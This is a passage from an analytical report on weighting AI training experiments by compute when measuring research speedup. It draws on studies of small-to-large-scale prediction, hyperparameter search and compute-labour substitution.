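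Swersky and colleagues point out that trying a setting on a related task can never reveal more than trying it on the main task. The program would therefore never choose the related task if it didn't divide the information gained by the resources used. In their illustration, the main task takes three times the resources of a closely related one, and the related task yields more information per unit of resources. An unrelated task yields no information, however few resources it takes.

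In the Gaussian example, the first small run yields more information per GPU-hour than the large run if the large run uses more than 2.9 times as many GPU-hours. The yield falls quickly when small runs are repeated on the same component. An eighth small run yields less per GPU-hour than the large run, even when the large run uses 100 times as many GPU-hours.

Klein, Falkner and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Hyperparameters on Large Datasets*, introduced FABOLAS, a program that selects how much of the dataset to use in each trial. They first trained 400 versions of a classifier on subsets of a dataset of 50,000 images of handwritten digits. A subset of 1/128 of the data, or about 390 images, was enough to locate good settings. FABOLAS often found good settings 10 to 100 times faster than other methods. The speedup was about tenfold for neural networks,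 whose training time grows in proportion to the data, and larger for some classifiers whose training time grows faster.

Klein and colleagues also saw something like the ceiling in the Gaussian example. When they restricted Swersky and colleagues' method to a single small subset, either 1/512 or 1/32 of the data, it improved quickly at first but was slower to reach the best setting, probably because results on the subset correlated too weakly with those on the full data. A subset of a quarter of the data worked best. The programs tended to move to larger subsets as the search went on.

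FABOLAS adds a fixed overhead to the cost of each trial, for the time the program spends deciding what to try. Research teams have a similar overhead, since someone has to set up each run and read the results. If this takes the equivalent of h GPU-hours, the small run in the example yields more per unit of cost only if:

0.75 ÷ (10 + h) > 2.16 ÷ (1,000 + h)

This holds when h is below about 520 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,000 at $2 an hour. Above that, the team should go straight to the large run. So if AI agents make runs cheaper to set up, a team that shifts towards smaller runs may be using its resources well, not just inflating its count.

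### Successive halving and Hyperband

A simpler approach is to start many short runs and continue only the promising ones. In successive halving, researchers repeatedly discard the worst candidates and give the rest more compute. They often keep a third of the candidates each round instead of half. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates the method with 81 candidates.

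| Round | Candidates | Units of compute each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search uses 405 units, whereas training all 81 candidates in full would use 81 × 81 = 6,561. If the team can resume the surviving runs from saved copies instead of restarting them, the search uses 297.

An index based on total compute records this saving as a loss of throughput. If a team switches from full training to successive halving and finds an equally good setting, I(1) falls by 94%. Alternatively, the team could spend the same 6,561 units as before and complete 16.2 searches in place of one. The indices would then record very different speedups:

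| Measure | Speedup at constant compute |
|---|---|
| Searches completed | 16.2 |
| Raw count, one entry per candidate | 16.2 |
| Raw count, one entry per candidate and round | 24.2 |
| Square root (α = ½), one entry per candidate and round | 4.0 |
| Total compute (α = 1) | 1.0 |

The raw count matches the number of searches if the log combines all the rounds of each candidate into one run, but it overstates the speedup if each round is a separate entry.

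The figure of 16.2 assumes that short runs don't eliminate the best candidate. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) works out when it is safe to discard a candidate. Suppose two candidates would finish with errors of 3.0% and 2.8%. Researchers can be certain which is better only once each error is within 0.1 percentage points of its final value. If the final errors were 3.00% and 2.98%, each would have to be within 0.01 points, which usually takes longer training. Candidates that learn slowly also need more compute before researchers can judge them.

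Researchers seldom know in advance how soon short runs become informative. With a fixed budget, they must choose between many candidates with little training and a few with a lot. Li and colleagues' method, Hyperband, hedges by repeating successive halving with different starting points. If the longest run is 81 units, it makes five searches:

| Starting candidates | Starting units each |
|---|---|
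| 81 | 1 |
| 34 | 3 |
| 15 | 9 |
| 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 81 |

The search that starts with 81 candidates saves the most compute if short runs are good predictors. The search that starts with five trains them all in full, so it works even if short runs have no predictive value. Each search uses up to about 405 units, so running all of them as a hedge takes about five times as much compute as running only the best one, which researchers can't identify in advance.

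Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisation methods. Klein and colleagues compared it with their own program, FABOLAS, and with standard Bayesian optimisation. Hyperband beat standard Bayesian optimisation on their simpler classifiers but took longer to recommend its first setting for neural networks, and FABOLAS was usually faster than both. *DEHB* (2021), which combines Hyperband with evolutionary search, notes that Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search. But Hyperband picks every candidate at random and doesn't learn from earlier ones, so it can fall behind in long searches.

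### Weights that follow from the theory

All of these methods treat compute as a cost. An index that weights runs by compute treats it as a measure of output instead, which makes sense only to the extent that larger runs yield more information. For any two run sizes, one can calculate the exponent at which the weights match the information:

α = log(information from large run ÷ information from small run) ÷ log(compute of large run ÷ compute of small run)

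The next table applies this to the Gaussian example, with a large run that uses 100 times the compute of the small one. The reliabilities stay at 0.95 and 0.8, and only ρ varies.

| ρ for small runs | Information from a small run | Matching α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.11 bits | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 bits | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 bits | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 bits | 0.98 |

If small runs predict large-scale effects well, the theory supports an exponent close to that of a raw count. Total compute is about right only if small runs are nearly useless as predictors. The exponent also depends on the ratio of the large run's compute to the small run's. With ρ = 0.9, it would be 0.46 at a ratio of 10 and 0.15 at a ratio of 1,000.

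These values assume that each run tests a different component, that all components matter equally and that bits are the right measure. The weights depend on these assumptions.

If extra compute only reduces chance errors, as it does when researchers test a model on more questions, a logarithmic weight follows. Suppose that ρ = 1 and that the variance of the errors is inversely proportional to compute. Let c₀ be the compute at which chance and real differences contribute equally to the variance of the results. Then r = c ÷ (c + c₀), and the information gain is:

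−½ log₂(1 − r) = ½ log₂(1 + c ÷ c₀)

This is the previous section's logarithmic weight with a fixed reference size, except that c₀ is now a quantity researchers can measure. For runs much smaller than c₀, information is nearly proportional to compute, as with α = 1. For much larger runs, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.7 bits.

If only changed decisions count, ignoring runs below a compute threshold may be more suitable than weighting runs by any power of compute. The researcher who was 90% sure got no value from the less accurate test, but any power of compute would still give that test some weight. The right threshold depends on how confident researchers were beforehand, so it would vary from question to question.

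A sweep is best counted as one experiment rather than as many separate runs, perhaps with some extra weight for more trials. If trial results are normally distributed, a sweep of 1,000 trials should get only about twice the weight of a sweep of 10.

Adding up bits across questions can also overvalue weak evidence. The invented team in the previous section ran 8,000 more one-hour tests and four fewer tests of 1,000 GPU-hours. If each large test would have yielded 2.16 bits, the team lost 8.6 bits. The short tests would make up for that loss if each yielded just 0.001 bits about a separate question, which requires a correlation of 0.04 between the short test's result and the large-scale effect. If the team expected most of the ideas to fail, evidence that weak would change almost no decisions.

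Rainforth and colleagues warn that expected information gain is only as accurate as the statistical model used to calculate it, and that simple rules of thumb can work better when researchers can't build an accurate model. For run weights, the most important input is ρ. An analyst who assumed 0.9 when the true value was 0.5 would credit each small run with nearly five times the information it provided.

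## How well small experiments predict results at large scale

The weight given to a small run should depend mostly on how well its result predicts the result at large scale. Researchers have measured this by making the same comparison at two scales and checking whether the same option wins. Small runs predict the large-scale winner well for some questions, such as which training data to use, and poorly for others.

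### Choosing training data

The most extensive public test concerns pretraining data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 datasets that differed in source, filtering and deduplication. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models and about 820,000 H100 hours.

The main measure is decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs for which small and large runs rank the same dataset higher. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. At large scale, the better dataset in a pair is the one with the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests across three fully trained models of 1 billion parameters. Averaging across models matters because scores from runs on the same dataset could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

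Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner at large scale in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and each small run used about 1/44 of the compute of a large one.

If the scores at both scales follow normal distributions, a standard formula converts decision accuracy into a correlation:

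decision accuracy = ½ + arcsin(q) ÷ π

Here q is the correlation between small-run and large-run scores, written ρ√r in the previous section. An accuracy of 80% gives q = sin(0.3π) ≈ 0.81. The next table also shows how many bits one small run would then yield about the large-scale result, and the matching exponent α. The table assumes that a large run uses 44 times as much compute as a small run and yields 2.16 bits, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

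| Decision accuracy | Correlation | Information from a small run | Matching α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.07 bits | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.31 bits | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.77 bits | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.69 bits | 0.06 |

For choosing data, then, the evidence favours an exponent of roughly a quarter, much closer to a raw count than to total compute.

But the 80% is an average over easy and hard pairs. Under the same assumptions, small runs would pick the right winner in 97% of pairs whose large-scale scores differ by two standard deviations, but in only 58% of pairs that differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. Developers who already have a good dataset mostly compare it with close alternatives, so their small runs may be less informative than the average suggests.

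The "large" models in this test are also tiny by frontier standards. Each took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Grok 4 took roughly 800,000 times as much. If the correlation shrank by the same factor with every further 44-fold increase in compute, rankings from runs with 150 million parameters would have a correlation of about 0.38 with frontier rankings and order 62% of pairs correctly. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the disagreement comes from random variation between runs, which wouldn't compound with each increase in compute.

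Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to runs of several sizes to predict performance at a larger size. In principle, a scaling law can predict that two datasets will swap places between a small size and the target size, while a ranking at one small size must get that pair wrong. None of the eight versions made better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute.

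Newer scaling laws may do better. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of models with up to 7 billion parameters, for data mixtures and sizes outside its fitting data. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. But these predictions help a developer choose between mixtures only if their losses differ by more than the error, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee better test scores when the data changes.

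*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) recommends comparing datasets by training small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, because the results then transfer better to larger models.

### Why some tests separate small models

Decision accuracy in DataDecide varied greatly between tests. Models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted the ranking better than chance were partly trained versions of the large models.

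Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explained much of this variation with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores ÷ its average score

Signal is the spread in scores among different models trained with similar compute. Noise is how much one model's score moves up and down when it is tested repeatedly near the end of training. Neither quantity alone correlated much with decision accuracy, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79. A test is of little use if each model's score is unstable or if every model scores the same.

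Small models get nearly all hard mathematics problems wrong, so counting correct answers barely distinguishes them. They still differ in how much probability they give to the correct answer. Heineman and colleagues measured this in bits per byte, which adjusts for the length of the answer. The table shows how often results on this measure at 150 million parameters predicted the winner at 1 billion.

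| Test | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| HumanEval (code) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average of all 30 tests | 77.0% | 83.7% |

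The second column of results partly reflects an easier prediction target. Heineman and colleagues apply the same score to both model sizes, so the 90% for Minerva MATH is the accuracy of predicting which large model would assign more probability to correct answers, not which would solve more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues scored only the small models by probability, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on code but stayed near chance on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics passed 80% only when they scored the large models by probability as well.

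Simpler changes can improve decision accuracy without changing the scoring metric. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects (of 57) with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised it by 2.6 percentage points. Averaging each model's last few scores raised it by 2.4 points for the 30-test average.

No formula based on compute can reflect these differences. The calculation behind the earlier table gives a small run an exponent of about 1.3 when it is scored on SocialIQA in the usual way, so it should count for even less than its share of compute. The exponent drops to 0.27 when the same run is scored in bits per byte.

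### Copying settings from small models

Developers also use small runs to choose settings for large ones, but the best learning rate usually changes with size. For one image-classification network in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate shifted about tenfold as the layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide. At each training step, some parts of a very wide network changed too much and others too little.

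The paper's remedy, called µP, scales each layer's starting values and learning rate with its width, so that all layers change at about the same speed whatever their width. This lets researchers tune a narrow model and copy the settings to a wide one. In a translation experiment, the same compute was enough for five trials on a model with 40 million parameters or 64 trials on one with 4 million. When used on the large model, settings from a typical search on the small model produced slightly better translations than settings from a typical search on the large model itself, with a quality score of 35.33 against 35.00. Copying the settings without µP made training fail.

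The largest experiment used a model with about 40 million parameters to tune a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. All the tuning runs together used 7% as much compute as training the large model, which then performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model twice its size. But two flaws in the comparison may account for some of the improvement. A repeat of the original training, meant as a baseline, mistakenly used a different design for part of the network, and the tuned model did its arithmetic at higher precision than the baseline.

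Researchers have since questioned why µP works and whether it is the best method. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, keeps the best learning rate similar across model widths.

In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried seven learning rates on models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from the number of parameters and training tokens. They then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. The models that used the formula consistently scored higher on general knowledge tests than models whose settings were copied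 from a 2-billion-parameter model using an extended version of µP.

Both methods rely on small runs, so this disagreement is about how to scale up their results. Small runs deserve a lot of weight when choosing learning rates. They are less reliable for settings that control overfitting, because the best values also depend on the amount of data, and *Tensor Programs V* advises against copying those settings from small runs to large ones.

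### Comparing architectures and optimizers

A comparison of two designs is fair only if researchers tune both, and small models are harder to tune than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many random combinations of settings on models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, a researcher needs about 37 random trials on the smaller model for a 95% chance of finding a good combination, but only 10 on the larger.

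Trying too few hyperparameter combinations may explain why many researchers have found scaling laws unreliable at small sizes. With 4 combinations per size, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law in models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. With 64 combinations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss at 268 million parameters. The first few trials here are worth almost nothing unless many more follow, whereas in the earlier theory of sweeps each trial adds less than the one before. An index that gives full weight to the first run of a sweep and little to the rest would undervalue sweeps like this one.

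Lourie and colleagues used their method to test where normalization layers should go in the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range and can go before or after each main block. The field took nearly three years to settle on placing them before. Lourie and colleagues used 1,535 runs with 4 million, 34 million or 134 million parameters, which together took about as much compute as 4.6 runs with 1 billion parameters, according to their own compute ratios. Their results also favoured placing the layers before the blocks.

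The researchers already knew the answer, however, and part of their analysis contradicted it. When they let each design have its own lowest possible loss, the fitted curves suggested that placing the layers after the blocks would eventually perform better at larger scales. Small errors in the fit grow quickly under extrapolation, so they trusted the comparison only near the sizes they had trained. They also limited their method to changes in the model, because loss is no longer a reliable guide to ability when the training data changes.

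An optimizer that is faster in small experiments can still be faster at large scale, but by less. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The fastest group, which includes Muon, trained a 100-million-parameter model 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model only 1.1 times as fast. Rankings could also reverse during a run, so stopping early sometimes gave the wrong winner.

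An optimizer's advantage may shrink partly because researchers scale its settings poorly as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that a common way of setting weight decay works well for AdamW but can be far from the best for Muon.

### Reinforcement learning

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that there is still little research on scaling laws for reinforcement learning. The largest study so far, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It models the share of problems that a language model solves after compute C as:

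R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start of training, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The formula shows how a short test can lead researchers to pick the wrong method. In an invented example, two methods start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its possible gain at 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 5,000 GPU-hours to reach half its possible gain. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads 30% to 27%. They are equal at 7,000 GPU-hours, and after 100,000 the second leads 58% to 49%.

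Khatri and colleagues found such reversals among real methods. They recommend fitting the curve to the early part of a run and comparing the predicted ceilings, not current scores. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

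Here, unlike in DataDecide, a "small" experiment is the early part of a run, used to predict the later part of the same run on the same model. These tests extrapolated by a factor of only two to three. The fits usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours because they were too unstable, so a shorter run would have been little help in estimating the ceiling. Even the first tests of design choices took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and later ones took 16,000.

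Predictions work best on the kind of problem used in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that fitted curves predicted mathematics scores well for models trained on mathematics, but were less reliable for coding and planning. One model kept improving steadily with the logarithm of compute, while another levelled off. This difference appeared only after the period used for fitting.

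*ReVision3D* (2026), a study of AI for three-dimensional medical images, tested ten training methods for 100 steps each. Three seemed to improve the score by more than the 0.050 expected from chance. When the researchers trained the two best for 400 steps, the gains fell to 0.046 and 0.017, so they adopted neither. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to select lucky ones, and running more short tests makes this worse.

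Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives the clearest example of method rankings changing with model size. Li trained Qwen models on school mathematics problems with several methods, including supervised fine-tuning (imitating correct solutions) and SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Among five of these methods, supervised fine-tuning was the best at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion, while SimPO went from worst to best. Only one of the ten possible pairs had the same winner at both sizes.

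That 10% decision accuracy exaggerates the problem, because many of the score differences came from the format of the answers. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%, but with more lenient marking the scores would be about 80.9% and 80.3%. Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models with a technique that updates only a small set of added parameters, and ran reinforcement learning proper only on the smaller models. The study therefore shows that small-scale rankings of methods applied after pretraining can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often rankings of reinforcement learning methods fail.

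Settings tuned on a small model may also transfer poorly to a larger one. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most influential settings, such as the learning rate, transferred less well than those with little effect. However, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's loss after pretraining strongly predicts its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. If small runs can show which changes lower that loss, they can also help predict the score.

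### The compute behind past advances

Another way to judge small experiments is to look at how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute went into the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

Some of the most important machine learning experiments needed very little compute. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could do that much computation in about 28 hours, for less than $60 at $2 an hour.

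Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half used hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and don't require a full training run to test. Some of these nine still needed many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s. An index weighted by FLOP would barely count the work behind ZeRO.

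Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that growth continues, the median will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

These estimates cover only the experiments in published papers, not the failed attempts before them or the earlier research they built on. They also omit most later tests at larger scale, so they measure the compute needed to propose an idea, but not to become confident enough to use it in a frontier model. Barnett argues that researchers under a compute limit would use compute more sparingly, which would allow more innovations than the estimates suggest.

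### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined how much those innovations contributed. An earlier study had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed to train a language model to the same performance by a factor of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small transformers, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Multiplying the results of separate ablations can therefore greatly overstate what a research programme has achieved.

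They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extending the fitted curves to a typical 2023 training run gave an advantage of 352 times. A better balance between model size and data also produced a gain that depended on scale. Together, the two gains accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

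Small experiments can lead to wrong conclusions about large models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded from small models that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of training data. Developers followed this advice and trained several large models on too little text. In 2022, a larger study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the error partly to how the 2020 study counted parameters and set learning rates, choices that matter most in small models.

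The transformer, by contrast, did come out ahead in small runs, but by less than at large scale. A developer relying on those runs to choose between the two designs would have chosen correctly, but one deciding whether a costly switch was worthwhile might not have.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on small experiments to argue that such experiments understate large gains. Its transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and its curves extend to about a million times the compute at which the fits begin. The two innovations still explained most of the reconstructed gains when the researchers made the difference between the curves' slopes 25% larger or smaller. But better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and the experiments didn't cover data quality or reinforcement learning.

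*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that most progress so far has favoured large scale but suggests another possible reason. Developers were rapidly adding compute, so they may have looked for methods that worked well with more of it. If compute had stayed constant, researchers might have found more methods that help small models, and small runs would then look more useful.

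### The case for large runs and the case for small ones

People who think most insight comes from full-scale runs can point to the transformer's growing advantage, the shrinking advantage of new optimizers and the reversals after pretraining. In each case a small test gave the wrong effect size or the wrong winner, and repeating it wouldn't have helped. On this view, a developer that runs thousands of small tests without large ones to check them gains little.

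The opposing argument is that small runs yield more information per FLOP, about 16 times as much as large runs in DataDecide's setting under the assumptions of the earlier table. A billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters, according to Lourie and colleagues, and that many small runs is enough to tune two designs thoroughly and repeat the comparison. A developer with only enough compute for one full-scale run learns how its whole recipe performs, but can't tell which parts helped.

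The two sides often have different questions in mind. The table shows how far the evidence reaches for each kind.

| Question | Scales compared | Support for small runs |
|---|---|---|
| Which training data is better? | 150 million to 1 billion parameters | Good with a suitable test; weaker for close choices |
| Which learning rate to use in pretraining? | 40 million to 6.7 billion; up to 3 billion to 12 billion | Good, though researchers dispute the scaling rule |
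| Which architecture or optimizer is better? | 4–34 million to 134 million; 100 million to 1.2 billion | Fair for the winner, poor for the size of the gain |
| Which reinforcement learning method has the higher ceiling? | First 16,000–50,000 GPU-hours to 45,000–100,000 | Good for stable methods on similar problems, but the early part is already expensive |
| Which method to use after pretraining? | 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters | Poor in the one study, which has serious limits |

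A single exponent for all research would therefore be wrong for most of it. An analyst could use an exponent of about a quarter for data comparisons and one much closer to 1 for reinforcement learning, where there is less evidence that short runs on small models predict results at large scale. The average exponent would then change whenever a developer moved staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

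Small and large runs are also worth more in combination, when small runs eliminate the weak candidates and large runs then check the winners at scale. A sum of separate weights cannot include this added value.

A developer could measure decision accuracy on its own questions instead of relying on published figures. Its existing records would probably be biased, because researchers usually repeat only the winners of small tests at larger scale. Those repeats show when a small run overstated an idea's benefit, but not when it led the team to drop a good idea. To detect those missed ideas, the developer would also have to repeat some randomly chosen losers at larger scale.

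## How the weighting changes the measured speedup from AI

An analyst who can't settle on an exponent can still work out where a measured speedup came from. The number of runs in any period follows from an identity:

number of runs = total compute ÷ mean run size

The raw count can therefore rise only if a team uses more compute or makes its runs smaller. In the earlier before-and-after example, total compute rose 1.09-fold, from 44,000 to 48,000 GPU-hours, and the mean run shrank 18.3-fold, from 104.5 GPU-hours to 5.7. Together these changes raised the raw count 20-fold, and smaller runs account for 97% of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

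The identity has no separate term for AI. Coding agents can raise the count only by keeping more chips busy, giving the company a reason to buy more chips, or making runs smaller. The same applies to OpenAI's record number of experiments per active experimenter, which equals compute per active experimenter divided by compute per experiment.

A similar formula holds for the other exponents, as long as the spread of run sizes around the mean keeps roughly the same shape:

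measured speedup ≈ growth in compute × (shrinkage of the mean run)^(1−α)

For α = ½, the example gives 1.09 × √18.3 ≈ 4.7, close to the true figure of 4.9. At α = 1, the second factor becomes 1, leaving only the growth in compute.

### Why a full cluster gives a flat index

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and keeps all of them busy. The chips provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, whatever the researchers use them for. If AI agents doubled the rate at which the researchers answered their questions, total compute would still be 7.2 million GPU-hours. Because the compute-weighted index adds up the compute used by all experiments, it would stay flat and fail to show the speedup.

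Agents can raise the index only by filling idle chips. If 7% of the chips were idle before, as in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, using all of them would raise the index by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.08.

Counting FLOP can show slightly more speedup than counting GPU-hours. If agents write more efficient training code and utilisation rises from 30% to 40%, the same GPU-hours deliver a third more FLOP. But if the agents instead found a way to train an equally good model with half the arithmetic, the team would use the freed chips for something else, and the FLOP total would stay the same.

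Buying more chips raises the compute-weighted index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A developer whose research cluster grew at that rate would report a 3.3-fold speedup every year, whether or not it used AI agents.

### Three kinds of help at the same compute

A hypothetical team uses 10,000 GPU-hours a month and completes 70 tests of 100 GPU-hours each. Another 60 tests crash halfway because of bugs, after 50 GPU-hours each, so failed tests use 30% of the compute. Each completed test addresses a separate question and yields 2.16 bits, like the large run in the earlier Gaussian example, while a crashed test yields nothing.

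AI agents could help this team in several ways without any new chips. They could make short tests easy to launch, so the team replaces ten full tests with 1,000 one-hour tests. They could catch bugs before launch, so failures use 10% of compute instead of 30%, leaving 90 completed tests and 20 crashes. Or they could find ways to study some questions with proxy runs a tenth of the size, so the team replaces 35 full tests with 350 runs of ten GPU-hours each.

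| Change | Raw count | Square root (α = ½) | Total compute | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tiny runs | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.86 if the tiny runs are useless; more if not |
| Fewer failed runs | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 1.29 |
| Proxy runs replace full tests | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 with good proxies, 0.87 with poor ones |

Preventing failures is the clearest improvement in the table. The team gets 1.29 times as much useful compute from the same chips (90% ÷ 70%) and learns 1.29 times as much. But the raw count and the square-root index fall, because the team launches fewer jobs that crash. All three indices would show the correct 1.29 if they excluded failed runs, which would require a log that records why each job ended.

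The raw count rises most when the team adds more tiny runs, but it may also be least informative then. The team loses 21.6 bits of information by giving up ten full tests. The 1,000 tiny tests would make up for that loss if each yielded about 0.02 bits, which requires a decision accuracy of only about 55%. Below that accuracy, the team learns less than before, even though its raw count rises almost ninefold.

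The log of the proxy runs is the same whether or not they predict large-scale effects well. If the proxies correlate with large-scale effects as well as the small runs in the Gaussian example did (ρ = 0.9), each proxy run yields 0.75 bits and the team learns 2.2 times as much in total as before. If the correlation is only 0.5, each yields 0.16 bits and the team learns 13% less than before. The square-root index is 1.7 in both cases. To find out how well the proxies correlate, the team would have to repeat some of its proxy comparisons at full size.

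### Whether labour can replace compute

Economists face the same choice of weights when they ask how much AI could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. They often describe research as a process with two inputs, compute (K) and labour (L), and combine them in a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can raise research effort without limit even if compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits how far extra labour can raise research effort. At σ = 0, extra labour does not raise research effort at all unless compute also grows.

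Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the way they respond to prices reveals σ:

ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

H is the number of employees, w the average wage and r the price of a FLOP. With σ = 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead a company to use about 2% more compute per employee. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose even faster than w/r. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

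They then tried a second version, because researchers may need larger experiments as frontier models grow. It replaces research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments that this compute could pay for:

E = x × K ÷ T

T is the compute that goes into training the company's models, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs at a thousandth of frontier scale, x is 1,000. Apart from x, E is the total-compute index with each run measured relative to the frontier, as described in the section on units. The regression gains one term:

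ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

Measuring compute in frontier-sized experiments instead of FLOPs reverses the result. FLOPs became cheaper, but frontier-sized experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. With this measure, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so compute and labour look like near-perfect complements.

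| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
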